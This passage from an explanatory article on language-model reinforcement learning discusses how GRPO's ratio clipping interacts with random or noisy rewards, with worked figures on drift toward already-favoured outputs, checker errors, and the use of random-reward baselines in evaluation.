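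However, the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of 12 checkpoints from the later training stage. The average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and even at the best checkpoint, four of the eight runs produced most of the gain.

### From coin flips to ordinary noise

The teams agree more about how clipping affects the model's confidence than about how it affects accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. These results, the derivation and the two-action experiment are good evidence that clipping can make a model drift towards outputs it already favours, even when the noise in the rewards averages to zero. Whether this drift caused the gains on MATH-500 remains disputed.

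The drift should be weaker when rewards are mostly right. In the formula by Plesner and colleagues, reversing 10% of the groups gives the ordinary objective a weight of 0.8 and the pull towards the clipping interval a weight of 0.1. At 40%, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and at 50% only the pull remains. The pull affects only tokens whose ratios have left the interval, which are usually rare in language-model training.

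A mostly accurate checker can still produce purely random rewards on some questions. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, and the checker has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer, regardless of its content. In a group of 16 answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one earns a reward. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, although it is no better than the others. Every advantage on this question is noise, so clipping can only make the model more confident in the wrong answers it already prefers. The same happens on problems the model always solves if the checker rejects some right answers at random, but there the extra confidence doesn't reduce accuracy.

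Narrowing the clip range to guard against noise therefore makes the pull begin after smaller changes, because the limits are closer for every token. It also slows the growth of rare alternatives that really are better. Raising only the upper limit to 1.28 gives a token with probability 0.02 slightly more room, up to 0.0256, but a token at 0.85 still can't reach its upper limit.

Random rewards can also serve as a control. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with a new reward, the improvement is little evidence that the new reward is good. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new training methods with such baselines and testing them on several model families. Each comparison also needs several random seeds because the results vary so much.
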